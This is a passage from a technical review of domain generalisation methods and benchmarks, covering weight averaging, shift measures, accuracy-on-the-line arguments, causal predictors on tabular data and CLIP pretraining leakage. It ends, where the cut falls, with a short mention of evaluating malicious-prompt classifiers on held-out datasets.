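Ramé and colleagues' second objection is that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which optimises flatness directly, does worse than averaging. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, SAM averaged 64.5%, and combining it with SWAD gave 65.5%, less than SWAD alone. These results are not decisive, because Cha and colleagues also measured flatness on PACS and found SWAD's solutions flatter than SAM's. But Cha and colleagues suspect that the combination does worse because SAM makes the collected parameters too similar, which fits an explanation other than flatness.

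On that explanation, averaging parameters works because it approximates averaging the predictions of several networks. Suppose $M$ networks have predictions with the same variance across training runs and the same covariance between any two networks. Ramé and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the averaged network is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance},$$

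plus a term that is small when the networks' parameters are close together. If the variance is 9 and the covariance is 8, averaging 20 networks reduces the last two terms together from 9 to 8.05. If the covariance is only 4, it reduces them to 4.25. Networks collected along one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so their covariance is high.

Variance is large under covariate shift because the training data barely constrain predictions on inputs unlike those in the sources, so different runs give different predictions. Under posterior drift, the error is mostly bias, which averaging leaves unchanged. In the colour-and-shape example, every well-trained network predicts from colour, and so does their average. Ramé and colleagues confirmed on Colored MNIST that weight averaging does not help in this case.

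Diverse weight averaging (DiWA) therefore averages the weights of networks trained in separate runs with different settings. All the runs must start from the same pretrained network and use moderate settings, or the average may perform worse than the individual networks. With 60 runs, DiWA reached 68.0%. Part of this came from training the final layer first, which raised pooled training to 65.6% even without averaging. Averaging the weights from different steps of a single run with the same starting point gave 67.1%, so using 60 separate runs added 0.9 points.

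The theory suggests a new use for domain penalties, which is to add variety to the runs being averaged. With paintings as the test domain in OfficeHome, averaging 60 runs trained on the pooled sources gave 67.7% accuracy, while averaging a mixture of pooled, Mixup and CORAL runs gave 69.1%.

### A stronger baseline

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) combines averaging with other improvements to pooled training. For a ResNet-50, the method has six components. The table shows how much average accuracy over the five datasets falls when each one is removed.

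| Ingredient | Loss without it |
|---|---|
| Averaging the parameters over the training run | 3.0 points |
| Starting from a network pretrained with stronger image alterations | 1.3 |
| Retraining on all the source data, including the validation part | 1.2 |
| Letting the network's normalisation layers adapt to the new images | 0.6 |
| Choosing the length of training automatically | 0.5 |
| Training the final layer first | 0.2 |

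ERM++ averaged 68.9%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary pooled training. With the usual starting network it averaged 67.6%, slightly below DiWA's 68.0%, but DiWA needs much more computation. Applying DiWA on top of ERM++ raised the average to 69.3%. On VLCS, however, ERM++ got 78.0%, below CORAL's 78.8%.

Using a vision transformer, Teterwak and colleagues report 78.6% for ERM++ and 61.1% for ordinary pooled training. These results depend heavily on the pretrained network used as the starting point, and some of the pretraining data may resemble the test images.

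A technique that improves ordinary training does not always improve results in a new domain, though. On PACS, Cha and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on the source domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on new domains from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%.

### Video, sound and other signals

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison outside still images. It covers tasks that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. It compares pooled training with eight specialised methods on six datasets, using the same data splits and base networks for each method. For every method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among them using validation data from the source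 domains, and averaged three runs. They trained 7,402 networks in all.

The table compares pooled training with the specialised method that had the highest average on each task. EPIC-Kitchens has video and sound of people working in three kitchens. HAC shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions. The motor task is to diagnose faults from vibration and sound under four operating conditions. The sentiment task covers video in different languages.

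| | Pooled, average | Best method, average | Pooled, worst domain | Same method, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| HAC | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 42.3% | 51.1% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 63.9% | 66.3% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for HAC and sentiment but hard to reconcile with the eight-point gain on motor faults. On EPIC-Kitchens, the gain in the worst kitchen was less than half the average gain. On the motor data, the worst condition improved as much as the average, but its accuracy was still far below the 99.8% reached by a network trained on that condition's own data.

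The table also overstates the specialised methods' advantage, because the winner for each task is chosen after the test. A developer has to choose a method beforehand, and the rankings are a poor guide. MBCD, which trains a network to imitate a running average of itself, came first on EPIC-Kitchens but last on motor faults, below pooled training. MOOSA, which adds puzzles that link the different signals, led by two points on HAC, but results vary by about that much between runs. With newer transformer networks, the best method beat pooled training by 0.7 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.5 on HAC. The nine methods did not include pooled training with averaged parameters, so the benchmark does not show how much of the specialised methods' advantage such a baseline would remove.

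Training on more varied data raised accuracy more than switching to a specialised method did. On EPIC-Kitchens, pooled training on two kitchens instead of one raised accuracy by 8.5 points, while switching from pooled training to the best specialised method raised it by 5.1. On the motor data, going from one source to three raised accuracy by 27 points, while the best method raised it by 8.3.

Dong and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models without training them on the sources. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best of these, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, got 39.7%, far below the 59.8% for pooled training and 64.9% for MBCD. On HAC, however, the largest version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, averaged 91.1%, higher than the 71.0% for MOOSA. On cartoons, the hardest domain for both, CLIP got 83.9% and MOOSA 54.8%.

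## Whether the benchmarks contain the shifts the methods assume

Defenders of specialised methods respond to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed results by arguing that most of the benchmark's datasets lack the shifts the methods assume. If colour predicts the label as well in the test domain as in the sources, a method that discards colour can only lose accuracy. Its low score would then be weak evidence of how it would do in a domain where colour is misleading.

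### New inputs and changed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (2021) sorts datasets by two kinds of shift. Under diversity shift, the test domain has feature values that the sources lack, such as a new stain. Under correlation shift, the feature values are familiar but their relation to the label has changed, as with the reversed colours. Let $p$ and $q$ be two domains, and let $z$ be the features that a stable rule would ignore, such as stain or colour. The two quantities are

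$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

where $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the domains and $T$ contains those that occur in both. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1.

In the colour-and-shape example, both colours occur in every domain, so the diversity shift is zero. The correlation shift is 0.8 between source 1 and the test domain, but only 0.1 between the two sources. If a new hospital used a stain that no source hospital uses, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift zero.

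*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but correlation shift can occur without posterior drift. In the variant of the example where a selection step reverses the colours, the correlation shift is just as large, even though the label probabilities given the whole image do not change.

Most existing datasets contain mainly correlation shift or mainly diversity shift, and most methods do better on one group than the other. Colored MNIST clearly has correlation shift, while PACS, with its unfamiliar styles, mainly has diversity shift. The earlier results fit this division. IRM beat pooled training by 12 points on Colored MNIST when the settings were chosen using test data, while MixStyle, which simulates new styles, did well on the sketches in PACS. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that specialised methods have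 an advantage when the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and involve many features at once.

*OoD-Bench* suggests using its estimates of shift to choose a method for a dataset whose shift is unknown. But measuring correlation shift requires labels from both domains, so a developer could not do this for a clinic without labelled data. The measure is more useful for identifying which kinds of shift a benchmark contains.

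### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with higher accuracy on the source distribution usually have higher accuracy on a new one too. This held across many models on variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the satellite images of FMoW and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. Formally, a pair of distributions has this property if there are a number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that

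$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}(f)\big)\Big| \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every model } f.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ rescales accuracies to enlarge differences near 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. When $a$ is positive, the models lie close to a rising line.

Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it instead shows a fault in the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and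 the model learned to look for the tube. A benchmark whose test patients also have tubes would give this model a high score, even though it could miss untreated patients.

In the colour-and-shape example, suppose networks differ only in the share $w$ of images on which they follow colour, and follow shape on the rest. Their accuracy is $75\% + 10w$ percentage points on the pooled sources and $75\% - 65w$ points in the reversed test domain. Each point gained on the sources therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, and the line relating test accuracy to source accuracy slopes down. If colour instead agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test domain, test accuracy becomes $75\% + 5w$ points, the line slopes up, and a method that discards colour has the lowest test accuracy.

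A benchmark rewards discarding colour once colour becomes less reliable than shape, which here means agreeing with the label less than 75% of the time. The correlation between colour and label doesn't have to reverse. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a similar general condition, that the spurious correlation must either reverse in the test domain or have its signal become weak enough relative to the noise.

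A simple model with numerical features gives an exact threshold. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and a stable and a spurious measurement each average $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The best classifier on the source adds the two measurements and is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the stable one alone. In the test domain, let the spurious measurement average $m$ and $-m$, with noise of variance $s^2$. The stable measurement alone then does better if

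$$\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} < 1.$$

This happens when $m$ falls below about 0.41 and the noise is unchanged, or when the noise variance exceeds 3 and the averages are unchanged.

Salaudeen and colleagues proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. They showed that these conditions eliminate "accuracy on the line", the positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They examined leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show this correlation.

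The line is an imperfect test, though, because it depends on which models people compare. Suppose every network follows colour on a fifth of the images and shape on the rest, but some networks make more random mistakes than others. As these mistakes become rarer, source and test accuracy rise together, up to 77% and 62%. Yet a well-trained network that used only shape would be right 75% of the time on both source and test data. The formal definition includes that network even if nobody has trained it, in which case it would be missing from the plot.

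A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a benchmark contains the assumed shift either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Reversals hidden in the average

A test set can also contain both kinds of example, those on which a shortcut helps and those on which it hurts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for the harmful part with a method called OODSelect:

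1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the sources, and record which test examples each one classifies correctly.
2. Choose how many test examples to select.
3. Search for the selection on which test accuracy has the lowest correlation with source accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest selections found with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower. The correlation was positive on the complete test sets.

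| Test domain | Test examples | Largest selection with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

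On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and $-0.60$ for the selected subset. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. At the camera location, the selected photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while those left out looked more like the training data, such as a daylight photograph of a bobcat in the middle of the frame.

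An optimiser that can choose any examples will tend to find low correlations, so its result needs checking. Random selections kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. Wrong labels remain a possible cause, because a better model is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabelled example. Such errors are unlikely to account for three quarters of the X-rays, but differences between hospitals in what counts as abnormal might. Discarding a spurious feature would not fix that kind of change in the labelling rule.

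The small selection for PACS supports part of the defence of specialised methods. If whatever makes models accurate on the other styles hurts accuracy on only 6% of the sketches, PACS is a poor test of IRM's benefits. The hospital and X-ray data contain more of the kind of shift these methods assume, but average accuracy doesn't show it.

### Changing one domain of Colored MNIST

Salaudeen and Koyejo tested directly how much the choice of domains matters. They added a fourth domain to the three in Colored MNIST, using one where colour agrees with the label either 70% or 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy in the domain with 10% agreement after training on all the others, with settings chosen on test data.

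| | Original sources (90%, 80%) | With a 70% source | With a 20% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| V-REx | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| Group DRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| TCRI | 56.4% | 49.9% | 65.4% |

Adding one reversed source to the original three domains moved group DRO from last place to first, with accuracy close to the 75% that the best shape rule achieves. For pooled training, accuracy in the reversed domain had been 35 points lower than in the next-hardest domain, and the extra source reduced this difference to 6 points.

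The arithmetic of the example predicts most of these results. With the 20% source, colour agrees with the label 63% of the time on average, so shape becomes the better signal in the pooled data. With the 70% source, the average is 80%, so pooled training still favours colour. Worst-case training should switch to shape even with the 70% source, because predicting from colour gives a 30% error rate on that source and predicting from shape gives only 25%. Group DRO's 36.4% shows that a network may not find the solution that is best in theory.

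Salaudeen and Koyejo suggest that pooled training does well on the usual benchmarks because their test domains are mixtures of the sources. This can't be literally true of the sketches in PACS, and even the 10% domain is slightly outside the range that mixtures of the 90%, 80% and 20% domains can cover. A weaker explanation is more plausible, namely that the sources already vary enough that the shortcut gives a model little benefit in training.

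They also rearranged PACS to make style a misleading cue to the class. The task is to tell urban subjects, such as houses and guitars, from non-urban ones, such as giraffes. In one domain the urban images are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings, and in another the styles are swapped. A third domain contains ordinary photographs. When settings were chosen without test data, a model trained on the pooled domains correctly classified 31% and 43% of images in the two rearranged domains and 98% of the photographs. The best version of TCRI scored 63%, 62% and 65%. It had the highest worst-case accuracy, but about 65% of the photographs in PACS show urban subjects, so it may have learned to do little more than label images "urban".

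Experiments with medical data gave a similar result. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods significantly outperformed pooled training only when an artificial spurious correlation was so extreme that pooled training did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than pooled training did on data without the artificial correlation. Pooled training can fail badly when the missing shift is added, but the specialised methods have often failed too.

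Pooled training can also handle some correlation shift if it has enough data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compares methods on another version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, pooled training reached 69% accuracy in the new domain, IRM 72% and a greyscale network 82%. With 2,000 images, these rose to 90%, 91% and 93%. Shape is a much better guide to the label in this version than in the original, so a network that learns shape well gains less from using colour.

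### Causal predictors on tabular data

It is hard to say which features of an image are causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) instead uses tables of personal information, where each column has a known meaning. Its 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each task has naturally occurring domains, such as racial groups for diabetes.

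They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. The causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A larger set of "arguably causal" features adds those that probably influence the outcome but may also be affected by it, such as obesity and diet. The full set also includes likely effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure, which are risky to use as predictors according to causal theory.

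Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models on each set, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and chose their settings using source data. The main comparison used 42,000 models.

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both the source and the new domains, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
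| Models using causal features did little more than predict the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM, risk extrapolation or another causal method beat standard models using arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned features on only one of them. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether students answer questions correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

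One objection is that the causal sets are too small, with only 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital. A rule that leaves out direct causes may be inaccurate and unstable. This objection applies less to the arguably causal sets, which have 15 and 1,445 features for the same two tasks and still did no better than all features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the data do not meet the conditions of the causal theory. The non-causal features had stable relations to the outcome, so they were also useful in new domains, while the relations of several causal features changed. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions fail on these datasets, but does not show whether causal predictors work where the assumptions hold.

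Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They write that their results do not contradict the theory, and causal features do better in their simulations once the shift is strong enough. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof, which they place on those who recommend causal methods. This seems fair for tabular data like theirs. Someone who cannot see the test labels has to guess whether a causal rule will be more stable, and choosing the causal rule never helped in the 16 natural tasks. But most of the tasks come from a single existing benchmark, TableShift, so the study cannot show how often shortcuts like the chest tube occur elsewhere.

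They also suggest that the full feature set may succeed because the domains are reweightings of one another, with weights that depend only on the features. Under this form of covariate shift, one predictor is best in every domain, and a flexible model with enough data comes close to it.

### What a fair test would need

A benchmark for methods that learn invariant rules must meet two requirements that are easy to confuse. Relying on the spurious feature must hurt performance in the test domain, and the feature's relation to the label must vary among the source domains. If it does not vary, every method without outside knowledge should fail, and the benchmark could not show which method is better.

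A reference model helps to check whether a benchmark leaves room to improve on pooled training. On Colored MNIST, for example, a network trained on greyscale images shows how much accuracy a method could gain by ignoring colour. If no such model beats pooled training, a tie between methods is uninformative. Galstyan and colleagues' breakdown of the test error can also show whether a method failed to learn useful features or learned them but combined them with the wrong classifier.

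Benchmark designers disagree about how much the labelling rule should change. *NICO++* (2023) uses theoretical bounds to argue for benchmarks with a large covariate shift and little concept shift, meaning little change in the label probabilities given the input. Such benchmarks can still test for spurious correlations, because a designer can reverse the link between background and animal just by selecting photographs.

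Other assumptions need different tests:

| Assumption | What the test domains should contain | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the sources | Known groups in many proportions, including each group alone | Worst-case training beats pooled training with balanced groups |
| Shared features | Unfamiliar inputs, with labels available afterwards to check the rule | Matching carries over to the test domain and reduces error there |
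| Shared prediction rule | A spurious feature that varies in the sources and does harm in the test | The method approaches a model trained without that feature |
| Difference that can be simulated | Real changes that the designers of the simulation had not seen | Simulated data help more than ordinary augmentation |
| Random draws from one population | Many domains, split at random into sources and tests | Risk falls at the chosen quantile of new domains |
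| Informative metadata | New people or places with different label rules | Real metadata help and shuffled metadata do not |

In each case the developer must choose the settings without test labels, and should put the same effort into tuning pooled training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also recommends using several test domains and starting from networks that were not pretrained on a large labelled image collection.

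Artificial reversals can test whether a method can work, but not how often it is needed. For that, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some correlations and leave others alone. Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar case, predicting deaths in a hospital before and after it changes its information system, which alters how staff record patients' illnesses while the illnesses themselves stay much the same.

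## What large-scale pretraining changes

A leave-one-domain-out test measures generalisation only if the held-out domain is new to the model. Researchers may keep sketches, for example, out of the training data, but they usually start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection, which may contain many sketches. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, a version of CLIP averaged 97.0% accuracy on PACS without training on the source domains. Many papers treat such results as generalisation. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), for example, describes CLIP and similar models as having strong domain generalisation.

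CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's.

The pretraining data act as an additional source domain, with captions as rough labels. If a tenth of the web images are drawings, the model has already trained on drawings, even though they weren't marked as a separate domain, and it no longer has to extrapolate to a new style when tested on them.

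The colour-and-shape example shows how this can mislead an evaluator. Suppose that a fifth of a model's training data, including pretraining, comes from the reversed domain. Colour then agrees with the label 70% of the time overall, so the best rule for the pooled data follows shape and gets 75% of the supposedly unseen test images right. An evaluator who knew only about the two official sources would credit the training method with discarding colour.

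### Drawings in CLIP's training data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from drawings in its training data. Earlier work had removed web images from the training data that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But many other images in the same styles remained, and at least 6.4% of the remaining collection were renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images).

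They therefore removed the whole domain:

1. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions have flat or simplified textures.
2. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the validation images a classifier selected were of the right kind.
3. They applied the classifiers to a web collection of 200 million images. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they discarded the rest.
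4. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way, because several contained at least 5% images of the wrong kind.
5. They trained new CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images.

The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
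| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The model trained without renditions was slightly better than the others on natural images, so it was not a worse model overall. Renditions alone are enough to explain the difference. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages, that the selection of natural images lacks, but the two mixtures lack them too and did as well as the random sample.

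The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales, which they could not test.

Some generalisation remains, since 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. A model trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Where the ability came from makes no difference to someone who just wants to classify sketches, but it matters for a domain that is rare on the web, such as tissue slides with one hospital's unusual stain, because CLIP's score on sketches is poor evidence of how well it will do there.

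Forecasting models show a weaker version of the same effect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested six pretrained forecasters and seven other methods on data from 2026, after the release of every model, so no model could have memorised the test data. Pretrained models ranked first on five of seven groups of data. Their largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. A classical method ranked first on electricity data, and no method was distinguishable from the others on exchange rates.

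Wikipedia page views also make up most of the pretraining data of one model family, TimesFM. On those series, TimesFM ranked an average of 0.53 places better than another pretrained family, compared with 0.09 places better on other series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the effect modest and caution that it is only an association, based on one family and one domain. If the effect is real, benchmarks need to hold out kinds of data as well as dates, and they can do so only when developers disclose their training data.

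### Staying close to the pretrained model

If a pretrained network already works in the test domain, training it further on a few source domains can reduce its accuracy there. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, found that CLIP averaged 61.1% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets of real images after ordinary fine-tuning, while a much smaller network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, averaged 64.2%.

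Their method, MIRO, starts from an imaginary "oracle" network whose features work in every possible domain. Training should keep the source error low while preserving as much information as possible about the oracle's features. Nobody has the oracle, so MIRO uses a frozen copy of the pretrained network instead. Let $z$ be the features of an image in the network being trained and $z_0$ its features in the frozen copy. In the version they use, the objective is

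$$R_{\text{source}}(f) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log|\Sigma| + (z_0 - z)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z_0 - z)\big],$$

where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of variances that the method learns along with the network. For each feature, the best variance is the average squared change in that feature, and the penalty then equals the logarithm of this average plus a constant. Doubling a feature's average squared change therefore costs the same whether the change was small or large. This lets a few features move a long way while the others stay nearly fixed.

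MIRO raised CLIP's average from 61.1% to 73.7%, but raised the ImageNet network's only from 64.2% to 65.9%. MIRO's theory includes a term for the distance between the pretrained network and the oracle, which training cannot reduce. CLIP's larger gain would therefore be expected if CLIP is closer to the oracle.

CLIPood, from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPood*, keeps CLIP's text network frozen and trains only the image network. It also keeps CLIP's way of classifying, by similarity to the class names. Let $S(x,c)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and the name of class $c$, and let $D(y,c)$ be one minus the similarity between the names of classes $y$ and $c$. For an image with label $y$, the loss is

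$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(S(x,y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big((S(x,c)+\eta D(y,c))/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ and $\eta$ are settings. The term $\eta D(y,c)$ gives each wrong class a head start that grows with its distance in meaning from the right one. Suppose that "dog" is at a distance of 0.2 from "horse" and 0.4 from "guitar", and that $\eta = 0.3$. The head start is then 0.06 for "horse" and 0.12 for "guitar", so training pushes pictures of dogs further from guitars than from horses.

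CLIPood also averages the network's parameters over the whole training run, using a U-shaped Beta distribution to give the most weight to the beginning and end. When both of the distribution's parameters are 0.5 and there are 1,000 saved versions of the network, the original and final versions each get about 22 times the weight of one from the middle. An ordinary moving average would give the original almost no weight.

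Both methods assume that the pretrained network already performs well in the test domain, or at least better than anything that could be learned from the sources. This assumption is about the web data and has little to do with how the sources relate to the test domain. It also fits the earlier finding that a description of an image's style helped the largest models least.

Keeping the model close to its pretrained version does not by itself solve the colour-and-shape example. MIRO would keep both colour and shape in the features, but the classifier would still learn from the source domains to rely on colour. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP could help if CLIP's predictions relied on shape.

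### What CLIP had already learned

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues ask whether these methods learn anything general from the sources. They first checked whether accuracy on a test image depends on how similar the nearest image in the pretraining data is. It did, but only weakly. A better predictor was the alignment score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector $u$ for the image and its vector $v$ for the correct label:

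$$\frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Each test image was given a score before any training on the source domains. After that training, accuracy was almost zero on the lowest-scoring images and close to perfect on the highest-scoring ones.

They then split the five DomainBed datasets at a score of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They trained every method from the same CLIP model on the complete source domains. The last row of the table shows results for a model that was also trained on labelled images from the test domain.

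| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| LP-FT (trains the final layer first) | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| SAGM (seeks flat minima) | 73.2% | 46.9% |
| Training only the attention layers | 78.4% | 51.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MPA (a simpler form of parameter averaging) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
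| VL2V-SD (imitates CLIP's image and text outputs) | 81.6% | 53.7% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6% | 55.3% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary pooled training made CLIP worse on both well-aligned and poorly aligned images. The best methods came within about 6 points of the table's last row on the well-aligned images, but were almost 19 points behind it on the poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and do not learn new ones that generalise.

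The figures support a milder conclusion, because CLIPood did learn something useful from the sources. Compared with CLIP before training, it gained 5.7 points on well-aligned images and 9.0 on poorly aligned ones. Part of the larger gain may be an artefact, because the poorly aligned group consists of images on which CLIP itself did badly. These images are also harder in general, since even the model trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on them than on well-aligned ones.

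Most of the remaining gap comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita's wildlife photographs. On its poorly aligned images, the best method reached 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for training that includes the test domain. On the other four datasets, MIRO with MPA was 8.7 points behind on average. On OfficeHome, CLIPood was ahead, with 63.9% against 61.9%.

An image can have a low alignment score even if its style was present in the web data. In most of the datasets, the labelled object in low-scoring images was often small, such as a car in front of a historic building. The split therefore separates images by how well CLIP recognised them, which only partly reflects which domains it had seen.

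### Leakage from ImageNet

The smaller networks in the older DomainBed results may have had a similar advantage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues compare two ways of using a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. Linear probing trains only the final layer, while fine-tuning updates the whole network. Fine-tuning makes more use of the source domains, so it should perform better on the test domain if that performance comes from the sources.

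On OfficeHome, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two were about equal on photographs, at 97.7% and 97.4%, but on sketches fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. In general, linear probing did better relative to fine-tuning the more a test domain resembled ImageNet. With self-supervised pretraining, in which the same type of network learned from ImageNet's images without their labels, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on OfficeHome and linear probing 43.4%.

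Leakage could explain why linear probing outperforms fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could also have damaged features that generalise. The link with similarity to ImageNet suggests that familiar images and labels explain part of the advantage.

This is why Yu and colleagues recommend starting from self-supervised pretraining or from random parameters. They also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains, which makes it harder to tune the settings to one of them. On three domains of NICO++, for example, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own settings, and by 0.72 when all three shared them.

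In a rerun of ten methods under the new protocol, parameter averaging with SWAD stayed first. Fishr fell from third place to eighth with one self-supervised network and to sixth with another. However, with the second network, eight of the ten methods were within 0.8 points of one another, so many of the changes in rank may be noise.

The proposal suits researchers who want to know what a training method contributes. A hospital that wants the most accurate model should still use the best pretrained network available. Self-supervised pretraining on web data would also still expose a network to sketches, because it removes only the labels.

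### Safety classifiers on new datasets

Developers of language models use classifiers to detect malicious prompts, and these classifiers face new domains whenever the style of the prompts changes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations and tested each one both on new prompts from its training datasets and on a dataset left out of training.

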